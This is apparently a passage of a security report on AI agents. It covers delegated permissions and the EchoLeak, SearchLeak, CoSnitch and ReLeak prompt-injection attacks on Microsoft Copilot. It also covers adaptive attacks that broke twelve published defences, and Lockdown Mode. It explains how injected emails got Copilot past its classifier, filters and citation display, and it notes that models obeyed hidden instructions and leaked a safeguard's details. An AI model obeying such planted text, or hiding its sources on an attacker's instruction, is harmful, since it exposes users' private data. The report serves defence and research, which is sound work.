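An agent may discover an hour into a job that it needs more access, when the user who started the job is no longer paying attention, and it then has to reach that user again. An existing protocol can send an approval request to the user's phone, but Kasselman and colleagues note that it does not work well for requests made mid-task. They also insist that clicking "allow" in the assistant's window is not authorisation until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading, which attackers already exploit by flooding employees with login prompts until they approve one.

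Shared channels raise a different problem, because the person who asks is not the only one who reads the answer. Suppose Carla asks for her team's salaries in a channel that Ben also reads. Delegated permission correctly returns the rows for Ana, Ben and Carla, and the assistant then shows all three to Ben. To be safe in the channel, the reply may contain only what every reader is allowed to see:

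{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben} = {Ben}.

If Ana joins the channel, the assistant can't share anything there, because she isn't allowed to see Ben's row. This makes the assistant useless for this purpose where colleagues work together. The strict rule can also fail later if a new member can read old messages. A private reply to Carla is simpler, and it leaves the decision to share to someone who is allowed to see the rows.

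Ben's assistant may ask a second agent for help, and that agent may call a tool that calls the database. If any link in this chain switches to its own service account, the request again reaches the database without Ben's identity. Passing his token along unchanged would preserve his identity, but Kasselman and colleagues advise against having tools do this, because each program that handles the token is another place where someone could steal it. A tool should instead exchange the token for a new one meant only for the next service. Inside a service made of many small programs, a transaction token can fix the details of one operation, such as the amount of a payment, so that a thief cannot reuse the token for a larger payment.

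However, tokens cannot control what agents write to each other. Lisichkin's *I'll just call you*, another DEF CON poster from 2026, examined agents that sorted bug reports and proposed code changes in one of Google's public software projects. An outsider could plant text that made an agent post a comment of the outsider's choosing. Such a comment becomes dangerous if a more powerful agent takes it as a request from a trusted colleague, even though the agents have not exchanged a token. Lisichkin presents the case as a failure of the boundary between agents with different privileges.

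### What the standards bodies have agreed

By December 2026 the basic parts of delegation were mature, but no finished standard described how to combine them for agents. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues contains no new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, so it is a serious candidate for a standard but not yet one.

NIST's concept paper, published in February, drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The institute plans to build example systems with commercial products and publish a practical guide. It will start with agents inside organisations and address agents from untrusted outside sources later. Fisher and Galluzzo expect consumer services to be harder, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if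 they share a password.

There is no agreement yet on what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion at the IETF's San Francisco meeting about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, a service might need to identify the program, the running copy, the parent agent or the user, depending on the decision being made.

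Naming the user also reduces their privacy. An agent booking a flight might reveal that its user has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without telling their employer. If every service receives the same name or identifier, the services could combine their records about the user. Kasselman and colleagues recommend disclosing as little as possible in each token. A request to a salary database must show that it comes from Ben, but an airline may only need proof that the agent is allowed to pay.

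## Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads with the user's permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot has the delegated permission that the two Slack agents in Beede's exercise lacked. When an employee asks it a question, it searches that employee's email, files and Teams chats, and it can read only what the employee may read. It answers only people who have logged in with a work account, so outsiders can't use it.

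In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could take private data out of Copilot by sending an employee an email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the employee did not have to click on anything. The permission checks worked correctly throughout. Copilot was allowed to read both the private files and the outsider's email because the employee was.

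### From a stranger's email to an answer

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Suppose an employee asks how parental leave works at her company. The search might return the company's leave policy and a message she sent telling her manager that she was pregnant. If an attacker has sent her an email with a passage about leave, the search may return that too.

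The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Searches like Copilot's often split a long text into pieces and compare each piece with the question. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own report, describes a long email they wrote to cover several common office topics, so that many questions would each match some piece of it. Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various subjects, but the report gives no success rate.

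The model now had the question, the policy, the private message and the stranger's text in one sequence. The stranger's text told it to put the most sensitive information from the other material into a web address. The attacker did not need to know what that information was, because the model picked it out.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. Less privileged programs can use such a program to reach files they could not open themselves. The model is again Hardy's confused deputy, this time serving the attacker who wrote the email. No part of the system checked whether the attacker was entitled to the file's contents, because the attacker never asked to open a file.

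The attack could take anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, and background details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It did not give the attacker the whole mailbox, and the attacker had to wait for a question that brought both the email and something worth stealing into the input.

### Four protections in the way

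Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model to catch what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if for the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ordinary business emails are full of requests, so a classifier that blocked every request would make the assistant useless. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections for training such classifiers are scarce.

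The attacker then needed a way to get the data out. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later academic study of the case, points out that Copilot could not send emails on its own. But a web address can also carry data, because opening it sends the full address to a server, including any secret it contains.

Copilot's second protection removed links to outside sites before the employee could see them. Copilot wrote its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that allows more than one way of writing a link. The filter recognised the usual way but missed another, a flaw that better code could fix.

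At this stage, the theft required the employee to click a link. Using an image instead removed that requirement, because browsers load images automatically, and the filter had the same gap for images as for links.

The third protection was a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load material from. The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list, so the browser blocked the image. However, the list included many of Microsoft's own services, some of which fetch material from other addresses on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

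The browser applied the policy as written. The mistake was approving a site without considering that a service there would forward requests to any server. The Teams service became a second confused deputy because it could contact the attacker's server when the page could not.

Copilot usually cites its sources, which might have exposed the attack if the employee had noticed an unfamiliar email among them. But the attacker had told Copilot not to mention the email, citing compliance as the reason, and Copilot left it out.

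| Protection | What it should have done | How the attack got past it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to a person | The classifier's reading of language |
| Link and image removal | Delete addresses outside the company | The filter missed one way of writing them | Code |
| Browser content policy | Load images only from approved sites | An approved service fetched the attacker's address | A rule that trusted too much |
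| Citation of sources | Show the employee where the answer came from | The email gave a reason not to cite it | The model's reading of language |

EchoLeak needed both a model it could mislead and a software flaw. A plain search page would have displayed the stranger's email and sent nothing. If the filter had removed every outside link and image, as its programmers presumably intended, the secret would have stayed on the employee's screen. Correcting the filter therefore stops this attack but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

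### The repair, and whether anyone lost data

Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, before Microsoft and Aim Labs made the attack public on 11 June. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have protected them earlier.

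Reddy and Gujral describe two changes. Copilot began to strip the overlooked type of link, along with embedded images, from incoming external content, which fixes the flaw in the code. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. These options keep a stranger's text away from the model, but Copilot's answers may then ignore a relevant email from a customer.

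Microsoft's advisory called the fault "AI command injection", according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), which gave its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The name suggests the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the NCSC warned against. It fits the link filter, which had a definite fix, better than it fits the model.

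Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody malicious had accessed sensitive user data. Neither explains how Microsoft established this. The company probably had records to examine, because the zero-click version sent every stolen secret through Microsoft's Teams service. Aim Security did not dispute the statement, though it sold protection against such attacks and so had reason to stress the danger.

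In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. It was real-world in the sense that it worked on a product in use, but no criminal is known to have tried it. The software developer Simon Willison described the basic method as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. According to Ravia, EchoLeak was new because the employee did not have to click on anything or direct the assistant to the malicious text, and because the attacker could take any data in the model's input.

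### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as another example of "the lethal trifecta", his name for the combination that makes such thefts possible. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In EchoLeak these were the employee's files, the stranger's email and the image.

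Each part is necessary for the theft. An assistant that can read only public web pages has no secrets to leak, even if an attacker controls everything it writes. If it reads private files but nothing an outsider could have written, an outsider cannot steer it. If it reads both but cannot send anything out, it may be misled into putting the employee's secret in its answer, but only the employee sees that answer.

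Unlike a classifier, this reasoning doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's text is, but it works only if the part is completely gone. A classifier that catches most hostile emails still lets some untrusted content through, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version passes, as researchers did with twelve published defences.

An AI assistant for office work can rarely do without either private data or untrusted content. Suppose an employee asks Copilot to compare a supplier's new offer with last year's contract. The offer is untrusted content and the contract is private. Under the rule that David C passed on, Copilot's privileges would drop to the supplier's while it processed the offer, so it could not open the company's other files to make the comparison.

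The route by which data can leave is usually easier to remove, and ordinary code can do it without relying on the model's judgement. For example, code could record that text from outside the company had entered the model's input, then display the answer without images or outside links. The employee would lose a few conveniences. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT also works by closing such routes.

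Reddy and Gujral suggest a weaker separation, in which the software puts tags around external text and the system prompt instructs the model not to obey anything inside them. This may help, but it depends on the model following that instruction. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the style of a text affected models more than its label did, which is a reason not to rely on the tags.

Blocking the route by which data leaves prevents data theft but not every kind of harm. An email could still lead Copilot to give the employee a false bank account number for the supplier, and she might send the money to that account herself.

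### CoSnitch, a year later

In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Sri Lanka CERT's alert, *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), it affects only people using personal Microsoft accounts. CoSnitch therefore does not show whether the repairs to Microsoft 365 Copilot work, but it shows another way attackers can use an assistant's legitimate access.

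The victim had to click one link, which led to the real Copilot website. According to Breached.Company (2026), the link's address contained a prompt and an undocumented setting that made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The victim saw no request for confirmation. The attacker could then take data from the Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts the victim had connected to Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack also tampered with Copilot's lasting memory to get past its safeguards.

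In EchoLeak, the model treated a stranger's email as a request to carry out. In CoSnitch, the website submitted the stranger's words as the user's own message, so even a model that obeyed only its user would have had reason to comply. The website plugins that accepted forged histories had a similar flaw. The general problem is called cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a logged-in person's browser send a request that the person never intended. The website's code can prevent it by requiring the user to confirm a request before acting on it.

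The model did make a mistake while the researchers were preparing the attack. Notebookcheck reported that they kept asking Copilot why a command could not run on its own, and that in explaining a refusal it named the undocumented setting and described the safeguards around it. United Nations University likened this to a homeowner reassuring a burglar by explaining how the alarm works. The disclosure saved the researchers some work, but keeping a setting's name secret does not control who can use it.

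SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis published in June 2026, is a closer comparison with EchoLeak. It affected the business version, and Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data an attacker could steal. This attack also began with a click on a link that contained instructions. ThaiCERT's official notice, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, states that Copilot searched data the user was authorised to access and put it into outgoing requests. ThaiCERT advises administrators to watch for unusual connections to the image service of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and to review who may read what. Narrower permissions would reduce what such an attack could take, but would not stop it.

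| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Version of Copilot | Business | Business | Consumer |
| How the attacker's text arrived | In an email that Copilot retrieved | In a link | In a link |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link | Click the link |
| Data within reach | Whatever was in the model's input | Company data the user could read | Connected services, including another company's |

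By 2026, attacks on these assistants could expose more data. CoSnitch reached Google accounts that users had connected to Copilot, so a flaw at Microsoft exposed data held by Google. Memory added another risk, because text that an attacker plants there can influence later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a separate set of flaws, now fixed, that let attackers steal data through Copilot's memory and its preview of web content in both the business and consumer versions.

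Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The EchoLeak fix took four months. Breached.Company found no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. Customers again did not need to take any action, according to Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

### Microsoft's layers and three new ways out

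Microsoft relies on defence in depth for Copilot. Delegated permissions limit what it can read, the classifier screens what reaches the model, and the link filter and the browser policy restrict what leaves. Copilot can also write and run short programs. Microsoft isolates these in a sandbox and guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft also offers the Defender check on each tool call.

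On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel. As before, an attacker sent an email and waited for Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot again stayed within the user's permissions, as Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report on the findings, notes. Microsoft's protections against injection failed to block any of the three, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The attacks differed in how the data left:

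- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Bing's servers passed it on to the attacker when the browser loaded the image.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background processing of the file opened the address.
- Copilot ran code that broke out of the sandbox's network isolation and sent the data directly.

The first resembles EchoLeak's use of Teams. SearchLeak used a similar route through Bing in June 2026, although it required a click. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed some routes but left at least one other approved service able to relay data.

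In the second attack, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A filter on the chat window would not have caught the leak, because the address was in the document. EchoLeak needed the employee's browser to fetch something, but here Microsoft's own servers made every request.

The third attack broke a deterministic control by exploiting a flaw in the code that enforced the sandbox's isolation. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. Agents built in Copilot Studio can use the same code-running feature, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

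Cato reported the three attacks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, file handling on 11 November and the route through Bing on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers and no attacks outside its own research.

The researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. This makes it easier for both Microsoft's testers and attackers to search a large product for an overlooked way to get data out.

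Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is fair for distinguishing a stranger's instructions from legitimate ones, where a classifier failed in 2025 and Microsoft's protections failed again in 2026. It is less fair for the controls on outgoing data, where Microsoft fixed each known gap. But Copilot gained new abilities in the meantime, and every feature that can fetch a URL, including one that runs after the employee has closed the chat, needs the same restriction.

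## Twelve published defences against attackers who adapt

EchoLeak's discoverers got their email past Microsoft's classifier by rewording it. An adaptive attacker studies a defence in this way and changes the attack until it works. Most published tests of defences against prompt injection leave such attackers out. Researchers instead run a fixed collection of old attacks and often report that almost none succeed.

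Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Many of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products rely on these kinds of defences.

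### What the defences do

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions in it, much like the tags that Reddy and Gujral suggest for Copilot. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. RPO uses an automated search to find extra wording that blocks known attacks.

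Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Against prompt injection, this means training the model to prioritise some instructions over others. In a typical example, the user asks for a summary of a document that contains a command, and the model learns to write the summary and ignore the command.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that check text going into or coming out of the model. A classifier scores each text by how closely it resembles an attack, and the software withholds any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate messages. Google keeps Model Armor's design private. The other three are small language models that their developers trained on harmless text and known attacks.

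Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the material it has read. If the assistant makes the same tool call in both runs, the material must have prompted that call, since the second run did not include the user's request.

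RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model, so they have little to do with access controls. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defences against prompt injection. For eight of these they used AgentDojo, a simulated office where an assistant has tools for tasks such as sending emails and managing a Slack workspace. They chose 80 cases, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal.

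### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks repeat one cycle. The attacker proposes a text, observes how well it works, keeps the most promising attempts and changes them. In the main automated version, a language model suggests several texts at a time. The test system runs each one, and another model rates the result from 1 to 10. The first model then receives a selection of earlier attempts with their ratings and suggests more. The search stops after 800 attempts on a case.

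For the defences outside AgentDojo, the researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, which also retrains the attacking model to produce more of what has worked. They ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote their own texts and could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

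The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of tries is the median for the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Tries until first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
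| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard appeared to block the fixed attack completely, but the search usually beat them within a few dozen tries. PIGuard resisted best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence. The two changes to the prompt had almost no effect on how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed or how many attacks succeeded.

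The retrained models did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case, though in those tests the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase or do a different task, not misuse a tool. Reinforcement learning also succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers.

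The successful attacks were adapted to each defence. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the successful texts presented the attacker's goal as a step the assistant had to complete before that task. Against the retrained models, the attacker often imitated the style of system messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' findings about style and labels. Against MELON running on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without information about how the defence worked. With that information, the attacking model wrote texts that had no harmful effect whenever the assistant was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

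Human contestants did even better than the search. Both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. Of the contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent. The contestants defeated every challenge even though most single submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning and MELON, for example, only 0.4 per cent of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1 per cent without a defence.

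### Training and a filter together

Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also worked when they combined several filters, but they give no figures for this. Their results do include one kind of combination. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist injection, and the researchers ran both it and the original model behind each of the other defences, so comparing the two shows what training adds to a filter.

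| Defence around the model | Llama 3.3: success | Llama 3.3: tries | MetaSecAlign: success | MetaSecAlign: tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

With a classifier in place, training hardly changed how often the search eventually succeeded, but it raised the median number of tries by a factor of two to six. This effect would not be visible in a table of final success rates. Whether it matters in practice depends on the resources each try takes.

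### The chance of passing two filters

Developers often hope that a second filter will catch what the first one misses. The chance that a hostile text passes both filters, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that a text passes B if it has already passed A. Suppose each filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, and an attacker sends 1,000 hostile messages. The first filter misses 100 of them. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1 per cent of the attacks get through. But if whatever passes the first filter also passes the second 80 per cent of the time, 80 messages get through, or 8 per cent. The second filter still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall in both cases.

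Filters that judge language are likely to make the same mistakes. They process the same words, and their developers often train them on similar collections of old attacks. They must also let through the same legitimate messages, so a hostile email that reads like an ordinary office request is hard for any of them to block. If the email gets through, the model behind the filters, which also interprets language, will probably treat it as a normal request too and may carry it out.

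An adaptive attacker makes the overlap larger, because the chance that a text that passes filter A also passes filter B depends on who chooses the texts. A developer might test both filters on a collection of old attacks and find that their mistakes are independent. An attacker who keeps every text that passes A can then reword it until it passes both.

Extra filters also add false alarms. If two filters each block 5 per cent of legitimate messages, and those mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75 per cent. If the filters make mostly the same mistakes, the second adds fewer false alarms but also catches fewer of the attacks that the first missed.

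### Many tries, and what they cost

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Raising that to 90 per cent takes 230 tries. If the filters overlap as in the example and each try has an 8 per cent chance, 28 tries are enough to reach 90 per cent. A program can send that many messages in minutes.

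The same arithmetic is also a reason for defenders to keep their layers. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance per try fails 99 times on average before the first success. If a filter detects those failures, the company can notice the attack. If it blocks a sender after ten failed attempts, the attacker has only a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding before the block. A mediocre filter can therefore be worth having as an alarm, provided somebody responds to it and the attacker cannot open another account.

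Attackers can avoid some of these alarms by practising elsewhere. Zenity, for example, attacked its own copy of McKinsey's agent. Anyone who can subscribe to the same product can develop the attack text in an account they control, then send the victim only the version that works. The company that runs the product may still notice the practice attempts, but the victim's employer will not.

Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers are a useful part of a wider defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a classifier as proof of safety. A test can show that a defence is broken, but a defence that survives the test might still fail against a stronger attacker.

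### How realistic the attackers were

The test gave attackers several advantages. When the search attacked a classifier, it received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which showed how close it had come. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. Each case also had a fixed user request, so the search could tailor its text to it, whereas EchoLeak's discoverers had to write for questions they could not foresee. The paper doesn't measure how well a text developed for one request works on another.

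The researchers chose generous conditions to test whether the defences could hold, rather than how much effort it would take to break them. In their view, a defence is not secure in any strong sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard suits an assistant that can transfer money or reset passwords, where one successful attack can justify a lot of effort, but it is too strict for one that can only answer questions about opening hours.

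The success rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and even among these, GPT-5 Mini did noticeably better than the rest. Without any added defence, the search succeeded against it in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, and the median success took 58 tries. The researchers expect that a longer search would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

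The paper left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen cases, the attack could not have worked against such a design. Five of the paper's authors helped design CaMeL, so they had an interest in the contrast, but they also warn that such defences suit only some tasks and make assistants less useful.

### Success rates in 2026

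Training has since reduced attack success rates. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write realistic injections and trained Gemini to carry out the user's original request despite them. The company reports that this significantly lowered the attack success rate with little effect on normal tasks. The general approach is the same as MetaSecAlign's, but the attacks come from a program that keeps searching for new ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that such training works only if the search for attacks continues during it.

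The best recent figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. These figures vary so much with the setting and the number of attempts that a percentage means little without both.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
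| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 browser environments, before safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. After 200 attempts, the added safeguards had prevented roughly a quarter of the successes, but attackers still succeeded more often than not.

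Putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts can give a misleading result. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, attackers would have succeeded about 98 per cent of the time after 20 attempts. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Some situations must have been much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts succeeded quickly in some and rarely in the rest.

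In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported coding figures from the Fable 5 card that show a fivefold improvement over Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks. The safety implied by the 0.41 per cent rate depends on what Anthropic counted. If it is the rate per attempt, 200 attempts at each scenario would produce an average of 0.82 successes. Those successes could all fall in a few scenarios where every attempt works. They could also be spread evenly, in which case 56 per cent of scenarios would have at least one success if attempts are independent. A developer choosing a model needs to know both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

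Browsing appears much riskier than coding, perhaps because a browser assistant constantly reads pages written by strangers. VentureBeat reported the 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and warned against comparing it with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's score covers known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model's responses. GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, failures rose from 2 to 37 per thousand, so newer models do not always do better. Google's card for Gemini 3 and Meta's card gave no figure.

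The route of an attack still matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed injections into the chat, but failed more often when the text arrived through tools or outside content. A model that resists planted text can also still misjudge whether it has permission to act. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

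### Layers that do not judge language

A second layer adds more protection if it depends on something other than the wording. Suppose code allows an assistant to send emails only to company addresses. Text that fools both the classifier and the model doesn't help an attacker get an outside address onto the list of allowed addresses. In the formula, the chance of passing B after A is then the chance of passing B, which is zero for an outside address if the code is correct. The attacker would need a separate weakness, such as the approved services that relayed data in the attacks on Copilot.

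Google uses both kinds of layer in its Workspace products. It retrains the models that look for injections and adds what it calls deterministic defences, which include sanitising URLs, limiting which tools the assistant can use in sequence, and asking the user to confirm an action. A central policy engine applies these rules, so staff can respond to a new attack by changing a setting instead of retraining a model.

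User confirmation is less independent than the other two because a person has to answer the question, even though code can guarantee that it appears. If the screen shows the assistant's explanation for sending a file, the person may be judging a story the attacker wrote, and may believe it for the same reason the model did. A better screen shows the recipient's address and the file's name directly from the tool call, because the attacker's story cannot change how they appear.

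## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and the software faults found around it

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to keep hostile text from steering the model. In February 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting designed for when such defences fail. It limits the features through which a misled model could send private data out, and ordinary code enforces the limits. Willison (2026) wrote that it attacks the exfiltration part of his lethal trifecta with mechanisms that no AI system evaluates, so devious text cannot bypass them.

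### What the mode switches off

Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles long reports. In September 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated the kind of theft the mode is meant to stop. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), an email with hidden instructions made Deep Research take sensitive information from a Gmail inbox and send it to the attacker's server.

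Lockdown Mode limits web browsing instead of disabling it. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of pages, a restriction meant to stop web addresses from carrying secrets out, as one did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that no live request leaves the company's network under this restriction. OpenAI disables a feature entirely when it can't give strong guarantees of this kind.

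OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, sets out what changes and what stays the same:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing pane | Users cannot give it network access |
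| Downloading files for data analysis | Off, though ChatGPT can still analyse files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Memory, file uploads, image generation and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant | Network access unchanged |

On company accounts, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode, which does not automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises them to consider both what an app can reveal and where it can put data. An app that only reads a company's files can give an attacker a source of secrets but is less likely to send them out. An app that can post comments may leak secrets if a stranger can see the comments. OpenAI therefore recommends against allowing any action that changes something unless the administrator knows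 who will see the result.

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode does not keep prompt injections away from the model. An injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file could "still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". As with Copilot, the user could get bad advice even if no data leaked. OpenAI also warns that data might leak through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques.

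### Seven stages of an attack

On 13 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced the mode, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argued that defenders should assume hostile text will reach the model and concentrate on stopping what follows. They call attacks of this kind "promptware", meaning malicious software in the form of a prompt, and divide them into seven stages. Setting the stages beside OpenAI's list of restrictions shows where Lockdown Mode acts:

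| Stage | What happens | What Lockdown Mode changes |
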